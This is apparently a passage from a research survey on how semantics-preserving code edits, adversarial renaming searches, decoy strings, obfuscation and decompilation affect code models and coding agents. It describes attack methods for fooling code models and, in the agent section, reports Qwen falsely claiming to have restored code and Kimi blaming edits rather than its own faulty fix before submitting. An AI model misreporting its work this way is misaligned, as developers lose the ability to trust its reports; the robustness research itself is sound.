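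The main target was code2vec, which predicts the name of a Java method from its body. It gave `sort` a probability of 98.5% for a method that sorts an array. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%.

Yefet and colleagues also attacked GGNN and GNN-FiLM, which choose the variable that belongs in a blank in C# code. They used only examples that the model originally got right, and compared their search with random names, giving both the same number of tries. These are the percentages of examples on which the model then failed:

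| Model and edit | Random names | Gradient-guided names |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, one variable renamed | 66 | 94 |
| code2vec, one unused variable added | 45 | 78 |
| GGNN, one variable renamed | 4 | 42 |
| GNN-FiLM, one variable renamed | 4 | 16 |

code2vec was so fragile that random names were enough to expose it. For GGNN, random testing would have missed most of the problem. In one example, renaming a variable to `scsqbhj` made GGNN fill a blank in a different method with the wrong field.

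### Choosing where to edit

An attacker also has to decide which part of the program to change. Ramakrishnan and colleagues try different kinds of edit with a gap left for a name or a string, as in `if (false) { int ___ = 0; }`, and use gradients to fill the gap. They tested models that predict method names, scoring them from 0 to 100 by how well the words in the predicted name matched the real one. For a standard sequence model that scored 37.8 on unedited Java methods, the points lost were:

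| Edit | Gap filled at random | Gap filled by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Wrap the method in a `try`/`catch` block | 2.5 | 9.4 |

The edit has the same structure in both columns, so the extra loss comes from the choice of one word. When the attack could pick from all eight kinds of edit, the score fell to 23.3. A single guided edit often lowered the score more than five random ones.

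Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, choose the place and the word together. They write the edited program as

P′ = (1 − z)·P + z·u

where P is the original program, z has a 1 at each place to edit and a 0 elsewhere, and u holds the replacement words. The attacker may edit at most k places. To use gradients, Srikant and colleagues let the entries of z and u take any value between 0 and 1. They improve z while holding u fixed, then do the reverse, and finally treat the values as probabilities for drawing an actual edit. Small changes make the loss jump about, so they also smooth it by averaging over ten slightly shifted copies.

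They measured success by the share of words in the predicted function name that changed from right to wrong, on 2,800 Python functions:

| Method | One place | Five places |
|---|---|---|
| Random place and word | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random place, word chosen by gradient | 19.9% | 37.5% |
| Both chosen | 23.2% | 43.5% |
| Both chosen, with smoothing | 30.3% | 51.7% |

When the attack made one edit, choosing where to make it added only about 3 points, and smoothing added 7 more. These figures are based on words, while Yefet and colleagues report percentages of examples, so the two are not comparable.

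### Searching with only the model's outputs

Gradients require access to the model's weights, which companies often keep private. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models*, need only the probability that the model gives the right answer. Their method, called MHM, proposes a random new name for a random identifier and accepts it with probability

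min(1, (1 − p′) / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the right answer before the change and p′ is the probability after it. If a new name lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, the ratio is 0.2/0.1 = 2, so MHM always accepts it. A name that raises confidence from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a ratio of 0.5, so MHM accepts it half the time. These occasional backward steps help the search escape dead ends.

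The attacked models classified C and C++ programs by which of 104 programming problems they solved. MHM made an LSTM misclassify 71.3% of the programs it had originally classified correctly, and made ASTNN misclassify 92.1%. ASTNN was more accurate on unedited programs (98.2% against 92.9%), but this did not protect it from the attack. In one program, renaming the variable `sushu`, romanized Chinese for "prime number", to `maxindex` changed the classification.

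MHM draws its names from a large list without checking whether they suit the program. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALERT, a method designed to choose names that a developer might plausibly write. ALERT hides a name, uses a language model to suggest replacements, and keeps the 30 closest to the original. It starts with the names that matter most to the attacked model's answer, each time choosing the substitute that lowers the model's confidence most. If that fails, it switches to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters sets of new names and keeps the sets that lower confidence most.

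Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on three tasks: detecting vulnerabilities, deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), and identifying a program's author. They gave MHM the same plausible names as ALERT, so the comparison tests the search itself. The figures are percentages of originally correct answers that the attack changed:

| Task | CodeBERT, MHM | CodeBERT, ALERT | GraphCodeBERT, MHM | GraphCodeBERT, ALERT |
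|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | 35.7 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 77.0 |
| Clone detection | 20.1 | 27.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Authorship | 19.3 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 61.5 |

The attacks worked best on vulnerability detection, where both models had been right only about 64% of the time before the attacks. Many of those correct predictions may have been close enough to the decision threshold for a small change to flip them. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023) reports a success rate of 4.2% for ALERT against CodeBERT on a different set of vulnerable programs, despite about 2,700 queries per program. A success rate measured for a model on one dataset may therefore not hold elsewhere.

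The authorship results are also weaker evidence of a fault than they seem, because names are part of a programmer's style and changing them removes some of the clues about who wrote the program.

### Attacks on newer models

All these models are small by current standards, and most produce only a label or a short name. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues still called on researchers to adapt such tests to large models whose weights are private, for example by finding harmful variants on one model and trying them on another.

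*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) describes an attack on code search that edits a piece of code so that a small search model rates it as a close match for a chosen query. The edited code also misleads larger and closed-source models. Yefet and colleagues had found no significant evidence that their attacks carried over from one model to another. If attacks do carry over, the weakness isn't specific to one model's weights, and keeping the weights private gives less protection.

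*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) combines structural edits with renaming. Its renaming step tries every available substitute for every remaining name, keeps the most harmful change, and repeats. With 10 names and 30 substitutes for each, a search that never succeeds makes 30 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 1,650 queries for one program. Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting the number of queries, the amount of code changed and the running time alongside the success rate.

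*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite programs and submitted the results to LeetCode to check that they still worked. The attack succeeded less often against models with 125 million parameters, including CodeBERT, than against UniXcoder (223 million) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion). This doesn't establish that larger models are easier to attack, because the models differ in more than size and the task is again authorship, where rewriting removes real evidence of who wrote the code.

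### Does the variant have to look natural?

Yang and colleagues argue that an attack should preserve the code's meaning for people as well as machines. In one of their examples, the MHM attack renames a variable from `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, while ALERT renames it to `queue`. They cite a finding that reviewers of two large open-source projects rejected 21.7% of proposed changes for bad names or broken coding conventions, so a strange variant might never get into a real codebase.

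Four experienced programmers rated 100 short C examples from 1 to 5 on whether the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT's names averaged close to 4 and MHM's about 2. When MHM used ALERT's list of substitutes, its ratings were almost as high as ALERT's, so the improvement came mainly from the list, not the search.

Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, extended the question to other kinds of edit. They first interviewed four senior developers, three of whom were unsure what "natural" meant for a code change. Based on the interviews, the researchers defined an edit as unnatural if it makes the code less readable or breaks the conventions of the surrounding code. Ten developers then judged about 1,100 edits to real Java bugs, with five rating each edit. They found 58.8%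 natural and 19.3% unnatural, and the rest fell in neither group.

These edits came from fixed rules rather than a search, but the results show how much the choice of edits matters. Natural edits accounted for only 52.4% of the cases in which repair systems failed, and including unnatural edits changed how the systems compared with one another. Even so, natural edits alone changed the output for 8.8% to 29.4% of the bugs tested, depending on the system.

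Whether an unnatural variant matters depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing a repair tool for ordinary projects has good reason to leave out edits that developers would never make. But a test of whether a model follows what the code does can fairly use the name `qmp_async_cmd_handler`, because the program still works the same way. The readability criterion would also exclude many placeholder names, although real programs often contain variables called `x` or `tmp`.

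A natural-looking name can even be a less fair test than a random string, which misleads nobody. For example, `queue` suggests a particular way of storing data, so it is misleading if the variable isn't used that way.

An attack that relies on an odd variable name is less of a security threat if a filter can catch the name. Yefet and colleagues tested a filter that finds the variable name that least fits the rest of the code and replaces it with an "unknown" marker. With the filter in place, their renaming attack fooled code2vec on about 26% of methods instead of 94%. The attack did not take the filter into account, and a search that did might have fooled the model more often. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (2025) uses a language model as the judge in a similar defence.

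### Average loss and worst-case loss

A benchmark that picks variants at random estimates how much accuracy falls on average. A successful attack shows that at least one variant makes the model fail, but not how common such variants are. A model can therefore lose little accuracy on random variants and much more under attack.

Suppose a model is right on all 100 programs in a benchmark, and each program has 1,000 equivalent variants. The model fails on 25 variants of each of 80 programs, and on no variants of the other 20. It therefore fails on 80 × 25 = 2,000 of the 100,000 variants, so testing one random variant per program would lower its measured accuracy by 2 points on average. A search that found a harmful variant whenever one existed would lower it by 80 points.

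Random testing can approach that figure, but it needs many tries. If each try is an independent random pick, the expected number of programs with at least one failure is 80 × (1 − 0.975ⁿ) after n tries per program:

| Random variants tried per program | Programs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 32 |
| 100 | 74 |
| Perfect search | 80 |

A second model could show the same average loss of 2 points on the benchmark by failing on every variant of two programs and on no variant of the other 98. Even a perfect search would then fool it on only 2% of programs. The two models are equally reliable on average for a developer whose code contains no deliberate attacks, but the first is far worse for someone facing an adversary.

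Random sampling gives some information about the worst case, because the worst variant is at least as harmful as the average one. In their study of coding agents, Mahmud and colleagues pick variants without looking at the agents' results. They describe the harm they measure as a lower bound, since a search guided by those results could only find something worse. ReCode's five-variant scores lie between an average and a true worst case.

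An attack's success rate is a lower bound on the share of programs on which the model can be fooled, because a better search might find variants that the first one missed. ALERT's first stage alone fooled CodeBERT's vulnerability detector on 49.4% of programs, and adding the genetic algorithm raised this to 53.6% for the same model. GGNN withstood the attack by Yefet and colleagues on 58% of examples, but a better search might still fool it on some of these.

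Chance failures can inflate an attack's success rate, just as they inflate worst-case scores, because a search that tries many variants may hit a random wrong answer and count it as a success. To rule this out, researchers can run the model many times on both the original program and the variant the search found, and compare how often it fails on each.

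## Program repair and coding agents in whole repositories

In program repair, the original program has a bug, so a semantics-preserving edit has to preserve the bug too. Older models that rewrite a single function fix far fewer bugs after some of these edits. The drop is usually much smaller for agents working in whole repositories.

### Repairing a single function

Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, started from 164 short Java programs, each with a hand-inserted bug and tests that detect it. They applied eight kinds of edit separately, producing 1,450 edited programs. Renaming edits changed only one name per program, to one that a developer might use. They dropped any program in which the edit altered the faulty line.

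The five models were versions of PLBART and CodeT5 that other researchers had trained specifically for repair. Each model proposed ten fixes per bug and got credit if at least one passed the tests. These are the published scores for CodeT5-base, in percent:

| Edit | Edited programs | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | 100 | 24.8 | 12.3 |
| Rename the method | 149 | 25.9 | 24.4 |
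| Rename a parameter | 162 | 24.8 | 24.4 |
| Add a log message | 173 | 24.5 | 22.1 |
| Add a `try`/`catch` block | 114 | 25.2 | 18.1 |
| Swap `for` and `while` | 142 | 26.0 | 23.7 |
| Mirror an equality test | 603 | 23.3 | 21.0 |
| Invert a true/false variable | 7 | 22.2 | 12.5 |

Renaming one local variable cut the scores of all five models by more than half, but renaming a parameter changed them by at most 1.2 points. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on naming patterns from their training. That reliance should make renaming parameters lower the scores too, so something about these 100 programs may have contributed.

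The published percentages also seem to be miscalculated. A score of 12.5% is impossible on seven bugs, because repairing one of them gives 14.3%. However, 12.5% is 1/(7 + 1), and most of the other scores also fit a formula that adds the number of repaired bugs to the total before dividing. If so, CodeT5-base repaired 33 of the 100 programs before the local variable changed and 14 afterwards, a loss of 19 percentage points instead of about 13.

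The loss from adding a `try`/`catch` block may not be a robustness failure. In Rabbi and Yang's example, the new block catches any error and does nothing with it, so the edited program could keep running after an error that would have stopped the original.

*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on real bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from established Java projects. The models saw the faulty function, a failing test and its error report, and reasoned about the cause before proposing a fix. The behaviour-preserving edits included replacing names with synonyms and making small changes to loops and conditions. The drop in success ranged from 4.0 points for GPT-4o to 16.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. Failures were most consistently linked to turning an `else if` into an `if` nested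 inside an `else`, while renaming mostly lowered success only when combined with structural edits.

These losses are probably somewhat too large, because de Koning and colleagues counted only bugs that a model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original, which favours bugs it fixed by luck. The bias should be small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 77.3% on the originals and lost 4.9 points. It fixed one bug in all ten attempts on the original and in none on the edited version, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

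None of the three models tested had a statistically significant loss on a smaller set of bugs from 2023. De Koning and colleagues think the contrast suggests that models had memorised some of the older fixes.

### What changes for an agent

A coding agent receives a copy of a repository and an issue (a bug report or a request for a change). The software around the model, called the scaffold, runs the commands the model chooses and returns the results. The agent can search for a word from the issue, open files, run tests and read the commit history (the record of earlier changes to the code).

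These abilities could make edits less or more harmful. If an odd name leads the agent to a faulty fix, a failing test may expose the mistake. But the agent has to find the relevant code before fixing it, and an edit that interferes with keyword search can send it to the wrong file.

The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves an issue if the tests for the fix pass and the tests that passed before still do. SWE-bench Pro is a similar set of 731 issues.

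### Fourteen edits and two kinds of decoy

Mahmud and colleagues ran the most careful experiment on agents so far, using 14 edits. Nine rewrite existing code, for example by swapping `if` and `else` branches, unrolling a `while` loop, adding a double negation or renaming a local variable. The other five insert code that has no effect, such as a condition that is always true or a `try` block that passes every error on unchanged.

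Some of the edits interfere with search. One splits a string in two. Two others plant decoys, which are unused strings or methods that match words in the issue. Suppose an issue complains about the message "Invalid date":

```python
# The line that produces the message, before and after
raise ValueError("Invalid date")
raise ValueError("Inval" + "id date")

# A decoy in an unrelated function
note = "Invalid date"
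```

A search for the message now misses the line that matters and finds one that does nothing.

Each edited repository, or variant, combines three of the 14 edits. Mahmud and colleagues choose the edits and most of the files at random, but always include the files that the developers' own fix changed. They never edit the test files. In a typical variant, the edits change about 7% or 8% of the lines of code.

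The experiment used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each run in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, for a total of 16 configurations across the two benchmarks. Each agent attempted every original issue 20 times, then attempted each of 20 variants once.

### Why each variant gets only one run

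Attempting each variant once is the best use of a limited budget for estimating the average effect. A single attempt is weak evidence about any one variant, because an agent may solve it once and fail on it the next time.

Suppose researchers can afford R runs, which they divide into K runs on each of N variants, so that R = NK. Let p be the agent's chance of solving a given variant, and define:

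- μ as the average of p over all possible variants, which is what the experiment estimates
- σ² as the variance of p from one variant to another
- ν as the average of p(1 − p), the variance that comes from luck when the variant stays the same

The estimate of μ is the share of all R runs that succeed. It is correct on average for any K, and its variance is

σ²/N + ν/R = (Kσ² + ν)/R

Any additional run reduces the effect of luck, but only a new variant reduces the effect of having picked unusually easy or hard variants. The variance is therefore smallest when K = 1.

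For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of solving half of the variants and a 50% chance of solving the rest. Then μ is 0.7, σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. With 20 runs, the typical error in the estimate is:

| Variants | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 points |
| 4 | 5 | 14 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22 points |

The drawback is that single runs can't show how much the variants differ in difficulty, which would take repeated runs on the same variants.

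### Small losses and higher costs

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. The largest loss was 6.7 points, for Opus in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Six of the losses were statistically significant, and chance would produce only about one significant result in 16 tests, so the edits probably have a real effect. However, the significance tests treat the 54 issues as fixed, so they don't show how large the losses would be on other issues. Opus had also already solved all 54 issues at least once.

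A few issues account for much of the loss. In the worst configuration, three of the 26 issues contributed about two-thirds of the 6.7-point loss, and on one of them Opus's success rate fell by 50 points. Most of the smaller differences on single issues can't be distinguished from noise, because with 20 runs per condition only a change of roughly 25 points or more is significant. Of the 432 combinations of issue, model and scaffold, 14 changed significantly, which is about as many as chance could produce, and some of those changes were gains. The better evidence for a general effect is that success fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79.

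Costs changed more consistently than success. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the average cost rose in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Verified the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from processing more text at each step. Some of this extra text would be there even if the edits didn't confuse the agent, because the inserted code makes files longer.

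### How the edits misled agents

Mahmud and colleagues read the records of 20 runs in detail. They picked many of these runs because the edits seemed to have had a large effect, so the cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

In one run, Opus searched the code of Open Library, an online book catalogue, for a keyword from the issue, and the many decoy strings in the results misled it. MiniMax avoided the edited core files of the web browser qutebrowser and looked for the information elsewhere, so it took longer to find the fault.

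Kimi made a different kind of mistake while working on pytest, a testing tool. One of the project's tests failed, and the code it referred to contained a log message that an edit had split in two. The failure was a valid sign that Kimi's fix was wrong, but Kimi blamed the odd-looking split string instead of its own changes and submitted the fix.

Some agents undid the edits. In another run on qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the commit history, found that the strange code came from the latest commit, and restored the earlier version before making its fix. Qwen did something similar on the plotting library Matplotlib, after claiming several times to have restored the code when it had not. Opus instead tidied up some of the strange conditions as part of its fix, which could introduce new errors. In a run on the Requests library, Opus read edited code several times without remarking on it.

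Undoing the edits is sensible, but it spoils the measurement because the agent is then working on the original program. This happened often in early trials when a variant contained many decoys, so Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys. Agents can seldom do this in developers' own repositories, where awkward code usually builds up over many commits and there is no clean version to restore.

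### Why robustness rankings did not carry over

On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least of the four models in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5). MiniMax lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5). On SWE-bench Pro, Opus had the largest loss in mini-SWE-agent and the smallest in OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and task, not of the model alone.

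On SWE-bench Verified, models lost an average of 1.3 points with mini-SWE-agent and 1.9 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, they lost 1.9 and 3.7. Mini-SWE-agent gives a model only a command line and keeps everything it has seen in one continuous record. OpenCode adds separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can hand parts of the work to subagents that keep their own records. A subagent misled by a decoy might pass on a wrong conclusion without the evidence needed to check it, but the experiment didn't test this or any other explanation for the difference between the scaffolds.

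Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. For an agent that solves about 85% of runs on 28 issues, the standard error of a measured loss can be as high as 2 points, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence of which model is more robust. Qwen's jump from 0.2 to 5.5 is less likely to be noise.

After the edits, only two models swapped places in the ranking by plain success, and their original scores were 0.2 points apart. An ordinary leaderboard would therefore not show the losses.

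### Other studies of agents

*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft, found that two coding agents were not significantly less successful when code was changed without altering its behaviour. The agents were Claude Code, running mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex, running on GPT-5.1-codex. They worked on 25 issues from two Java projects, with ten runs on each version of the code. One changed version replaced about 900 names per issue with similar ones, another also changed control flow, and a third also reordered the methods in each class.

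Average scores changed by +1.6 to +2.6 points for Claude Code and by −0.3 to +1.3 for Codex. Repeated runs on the same version varied more than that; their standard deviation averaged 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. Most of the variation came from runs that scored zero because the agent's code didn't compile.

A difference can exist without being statistically significant, so Drăgoi also tested whether scores on the edited versions stayed within 2.5 points of the original. They did for 19 of 25 issues with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex, and the results for the remaining issues were inconclusive.

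This evidence is weaker than it looks because the score is the percentage of tests that pass, and most issues had between 100 and 400 tests. If an issue had 300 tests and only three covered the fix, an agent that failed only those three would still score 99%. The edits were also fairly mild. The new names resembled the old ones, and Drăgoi updated the issue descriptions to match, so an agent could still find the relevant code by searching for a name from the issue.

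With all the edits applied, both agents made roughly 14% more searches and read about 15% more lines. Only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant, and that result was based on 13 issues.

Drăgoi contrasts these results with the larger losses of models that work without tools and suggests that running tests lets agents correct their mistakes. That is plausible, but the agents also used newer models. The comparison includes Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, in which the largest losses probably come from counting missing programs as failures.

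Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, compared tidy and messy versions of six repositories. They work at SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code quality. The messy versions had problems such as duplicated logic, dead code and very long functions. In 660 runs, Claude Code passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on tidy code and 92.1% on messy code. On tidy code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

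Tidy code needed fewer input tokens on only 16 of 27 tasks. The savings were largest where descriptive names helped with search. In one project, two functions several hundred lines long had become short ones that each called about ten named helpers. Claude Code could search for the right helper directly, and used 35% fewer input tokens.

Edits designed to hide how a repository fits together lower success rates much more. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) routed imports through chains of four extra files, moved constants into separate data files, and renamed the file that needed fixing while placing slightly altered copies nearby. Eight models in mini-SWE-agent averaged 66.8% on SWE-bench Verified before these changes and 49.8% after them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next from 69.2% to 42.6%. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues,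 2026) found that renaming throughout a repository can also lower success on well-known issues by several points. However, its full set of changes caused no loss on issues newer than the model tested.

The drop Li and colleagues measured partly reflects extra work. In the original repositories, GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved. The changes spread the necessary information over several files, and the average number of files the eight models opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. A human developer would also have had to open more files.

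## Obfuscated, minified and decompiled code

Most of the edits so far were made for experiments, but some everyday processes also rewrite programs without changing what they do. Companies minify web page code so it loads faster, compile programs so machines can run them, and obfuscate programs so competitors struggle to read them. Anyone who later studies the result, such as a security analyst examining malware, must work without most of the original names.

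### What each process removes

Here is the counting function in C:

```c
// Count the even numbers.
int count_even(int *numbers, int length) {
    int count = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++) {
        if (numbers[i] % 2 == 0)
            count++;
    }
    return count;
}
```

A minifier removes comments and layout and shortens the names. Most minifiers work on JavaScript, but the same treatment would turn the C function into this:

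```c
int a(int*b,int c){int d=0;for(int e=0;e<c;e++)if(b[e]%2==0)d++;return d;}
```

A formatting tool can restore the layout, but not the names.

Compilation removes much more. Machine code has no comments, variable names or declared types. Function names can survive in a separate table, but developers often strip it out before release. The compiler may also unroll loops, delete dead code and copy small functions into the places that call them. A decompiler works backwards from the machine code to something like C. Ghidra, a widely used one, might produce this:

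```c
int FUN_00101139(long param_1, int param_2)
{
  int local_10;
  int local_c;

  local_10 = 0;
  for (local_c = 0; local_c < param_2; local_c = local_c + 1) {
    if ((*(uint *)(param_1 + (long)local_c * 4) & 1) == 0) {
      local_10 = local_10 + 1;
    }
  }
  return local_10;
}
```

The list has become a memory address, and the code finds each number by counting forward four bytes at a time. The test `& 1` checks the last binary digit, which is 0 for even numbers. Many source programs compile to the same instructions, so no decompiler can determine which one the programmer wrote.

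Obfuscation deliberately makes code hard to read. Java obfuscators can give a class and a method the same meaningless name, or name a method `if`, which compiled Java allows but source code doesn't. Some also encrypt strings, replacing readable messages with calls to a decryption function, and turn simple branches into nested conditions and jumps.

### Guessing the lost names

Name recovery tools read code with meaningless names and propose better ones. JSNice (2015) did this for minified JavaScript, using a statistical model of how names occur together in existing programs. DIRE (2019) used a neural network to name the variables in decompiled C. General-purpose language models can now do the task without special training.

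The usual score is the percentage of guesses that match the original name exactly, which is too strict. *More Context, Mixed Results* (Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that an obfuscator had renamed `g`. A Qwen model correctly restored its name, `isReadable`, and two of the other four names. For the remaining two, it guessed `getResource` instead of `getURL` and `logger` instead of `log`. These would serve a reader almost as well, but they count as wrong under exact matching, so the answer scores only 60%.

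Scores that give partial credit have their own problems. Splitting names into words gives `getResource` some credit for sharing "get" with the original, but gives `logger` and `log` none because they share no whole word. Comparing letters gives that pair 50%. Scores that use a neural network to compare meanings can be far too high. One older tool recovered no names exactly and still scored 67.6 out of 100 on such a measure, while the best language model scored 81.5.

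Good guesses at variable names help people understand code. Queyrut and colleagues cite a user study of an earlier tool, VarBERT, in which scores on code understanding rose from 55% to 67% for functions where the tool had recovered at least three-quarters of the variable names.

### When more context helps

Queyrut and colleagues tested three models on 51 recent Java projects, which they had put through three obfuscators with only renaming turned on. In the detection task, the model had to identify which names in a method the obfuscator had replaced. Names from outside libraries stay readable and ordinary code also contains short names, so this isn't trivial. In the recovery task, the model received the list of replaced names and had to propose the originals.

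The researchers also varied how much of the surrounding code the model saw, all of it obfuscated too. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the three, averaged over the obfuscators. The detection score is F1, the measure used in the smart-contract tests, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Code shown | Detection score | Names recovered exactly, % |
|---|---|---|
| The method alone | 83.2 | 9.9 |
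| Plus an outline of its class | 81.2 | 13.5 |
| Plus the whole class | 64.6 | 15.8 |
| Plus methods that call it or that it calls | 70.3 | 16.4 |
| The method and similar code from the project | 66.1 | 14.3 |
| The method and one or two look-ups of the model's choice | 89.2 | 12.1 |

Giving DeepSeek more code improved its guesses at names but often made it worse at spotting which names had been replaced. The two tasks need different evidence. A name like `g` looks suspicious on its own, and Queyrut and colleagues suggest that the rest of the class may be a distraction. To work out what a field called `g` stands for, it helps to see where else the program uses it.

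The other two models gained less from extra code in recovery. In detection, letting the model choose what to look up helped all three, and Qwen's score rose from about 21 with the method alone to 84. The look-ups returned very little code, so some of that gain may come from first asking the model which names looked unclear, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Class names were the hardest to detect, with an average score of 48, compared with 61 for fields (the data an object stores) and 63 for methods. Field names were the easiest to recover. Given similar code from the project, DeepSeek recovered 32.9% of field names exactly, 13.3% of class names and 10.4% of method names. Queyrut and colleagues suggest that a method often contains enough evidence of what a field is for, while a class name may refer to an idea defined elsewhere in the program.

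These recovery figures apply only when someone has already marked the replaced names. Qwen and the third model, OLMo, lost about half of their exact matches when they had to find those names themselves.

A smaller test on 100 methods combined renaming with other kinds of obfuscation. Encrypting strings lowered OLMo's detection score only from 57.9 to 57.0, but distorting the control flow lowered it to 46.1. Qwen's score fell by less than a point with encrypted strings and by 4.5 points with distorted control flow. The names were equally meaningless in every version, so the extra loss must come from the structure.

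### Searching for code without names

In *CLARC*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested code search on 1,245 C and C++ functions from GitHub. They had language models write search queries that described each function's purpose without using the names in its code. They then replaced those names with placeholders such as `func_a` or with random strings, or compiled the functions to assembly, a readable form of machine code.

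The scores below are for two commercial models, on the same scale as the Face/Off tests of code search, where 100 is perfect:

| Model and type of function | Original | Placeholders | Random names | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage, standard library only | 86.9 | 84.2 | 80.7 | 29.0 |
| Voyage, custom types | 92.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 | 28.8 |
| Voyage, helper functions | 85.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 15.2 |
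| OpenAI, standard library only | 80.2 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 8.6 |
| OpenAI, custom types | 81.7 | 37.1 | 27.6 | 5.2 |
| OpenAI, helper functions | 78.8 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 3.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial text more than on what the code does. The results for Voyage's model suggest a milder conclusion. On functions that use only the standard library, placeholders lowered its score by less than 3 points, so it could evidently match a description to the code's logic when the function contained all of that logic. The losses were much larger for functions built on custom types. For example, one function in the benchmark checks whether either of two fields in a structure called `OptAnc` contains a certain flag. Without the names, even a human reader couldn't tell from the function what the flag means.

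The effect of helper functions is harder to explain this way, because the versions in the table include the helpers' code. Some of the information in the names was therefore still available, but the model would have had to infer it from several functions at once. These search models turn each function into a list of numbers in a single pass, so they can't reason step by step.

After training on the benchmark's own data, CodeT5+, a small, older model, improved on every version of the code but still did much better with the original names than without them. OASIS, a stronger model, mostly got worse after the same training.

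### Decompiling with language models

Language models can also turn machine code, or a decompiler's rough output, into cleaner source code. The main measure of success is the re-execution rate, the percentage of functions that compile again and pass their tests.

Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran the broadest comparison. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without the table of names, which made 45,000 samples. One of the systems they tested, *SK2Decompile* (2025), first recovers a function's structure and then uses a second model to name things. These are some of the average re-execution rates:

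| System | Input and method | Rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | decompiler output, repeated repair with feedback | 58 |
| FidelityGPT | decompiler output, one round of correction | 35 |
| SK2Decompile | decompiler output, structure then names | 33 |
| LLM4Decompile | decompiler output, one pass | 26 |
| LLM4Decompile | assembly, one pass | 5 |
| Nova | assembly, one pass | 3 |

Stripping the table of names made little difference to the best systems' re-execution rates. Compilation usually removes variable names already, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of losing function names. A small effect is plausible because a model can translate a function operation by operation without knowing the function's purpose.

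Success rates depend heavily on the test. *SK2Decompile* reports about 70% on a version of HumanEval and 60% on MBPP. These are roughly twice its rate in the wider comparison, which included unfamiliar processors and used output from a decompiler the model had not been trained on. *ALT4Decompile* (2025), which first rearranges assembly to look more like C, passed 70.4% of test cases on another benchmark and also outperformed competing methods on obfuscated programs. Very small models have also become useful. *CoDe-R* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports the first model with 1.3 billion parameters to exceed 50% on HumanEval.

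Recovered code can pass its tests and still behave differently from the original. Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026), in *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, generated many new inputs for each function and compared how the recovered code and the original behaved on them. Of the recovered functions that had passed all their original tests, 4.9% behaved differently on at least one new input, and for one system the figure was 13%. For one function, two systems produced versions that passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 70 and 66 of 100 new inputs.

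Liu and colleagues also found that cleaner decompiled code can be less faithful to the original program. On functions from real GitHub libraries, the strongest model for tidying up Ghidra's output raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved like the original fell from 74% to 62%. Ghidra marks what it can't work out with visible placeholders, but the language models tended to fill those gaps with invented types, fields and checks, which are much harder to notice.

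### Checking against the original

Matching decompilation sets a stricter standard, requiring the recovered source code to compile to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte. This can be checked automatically, without test cases.

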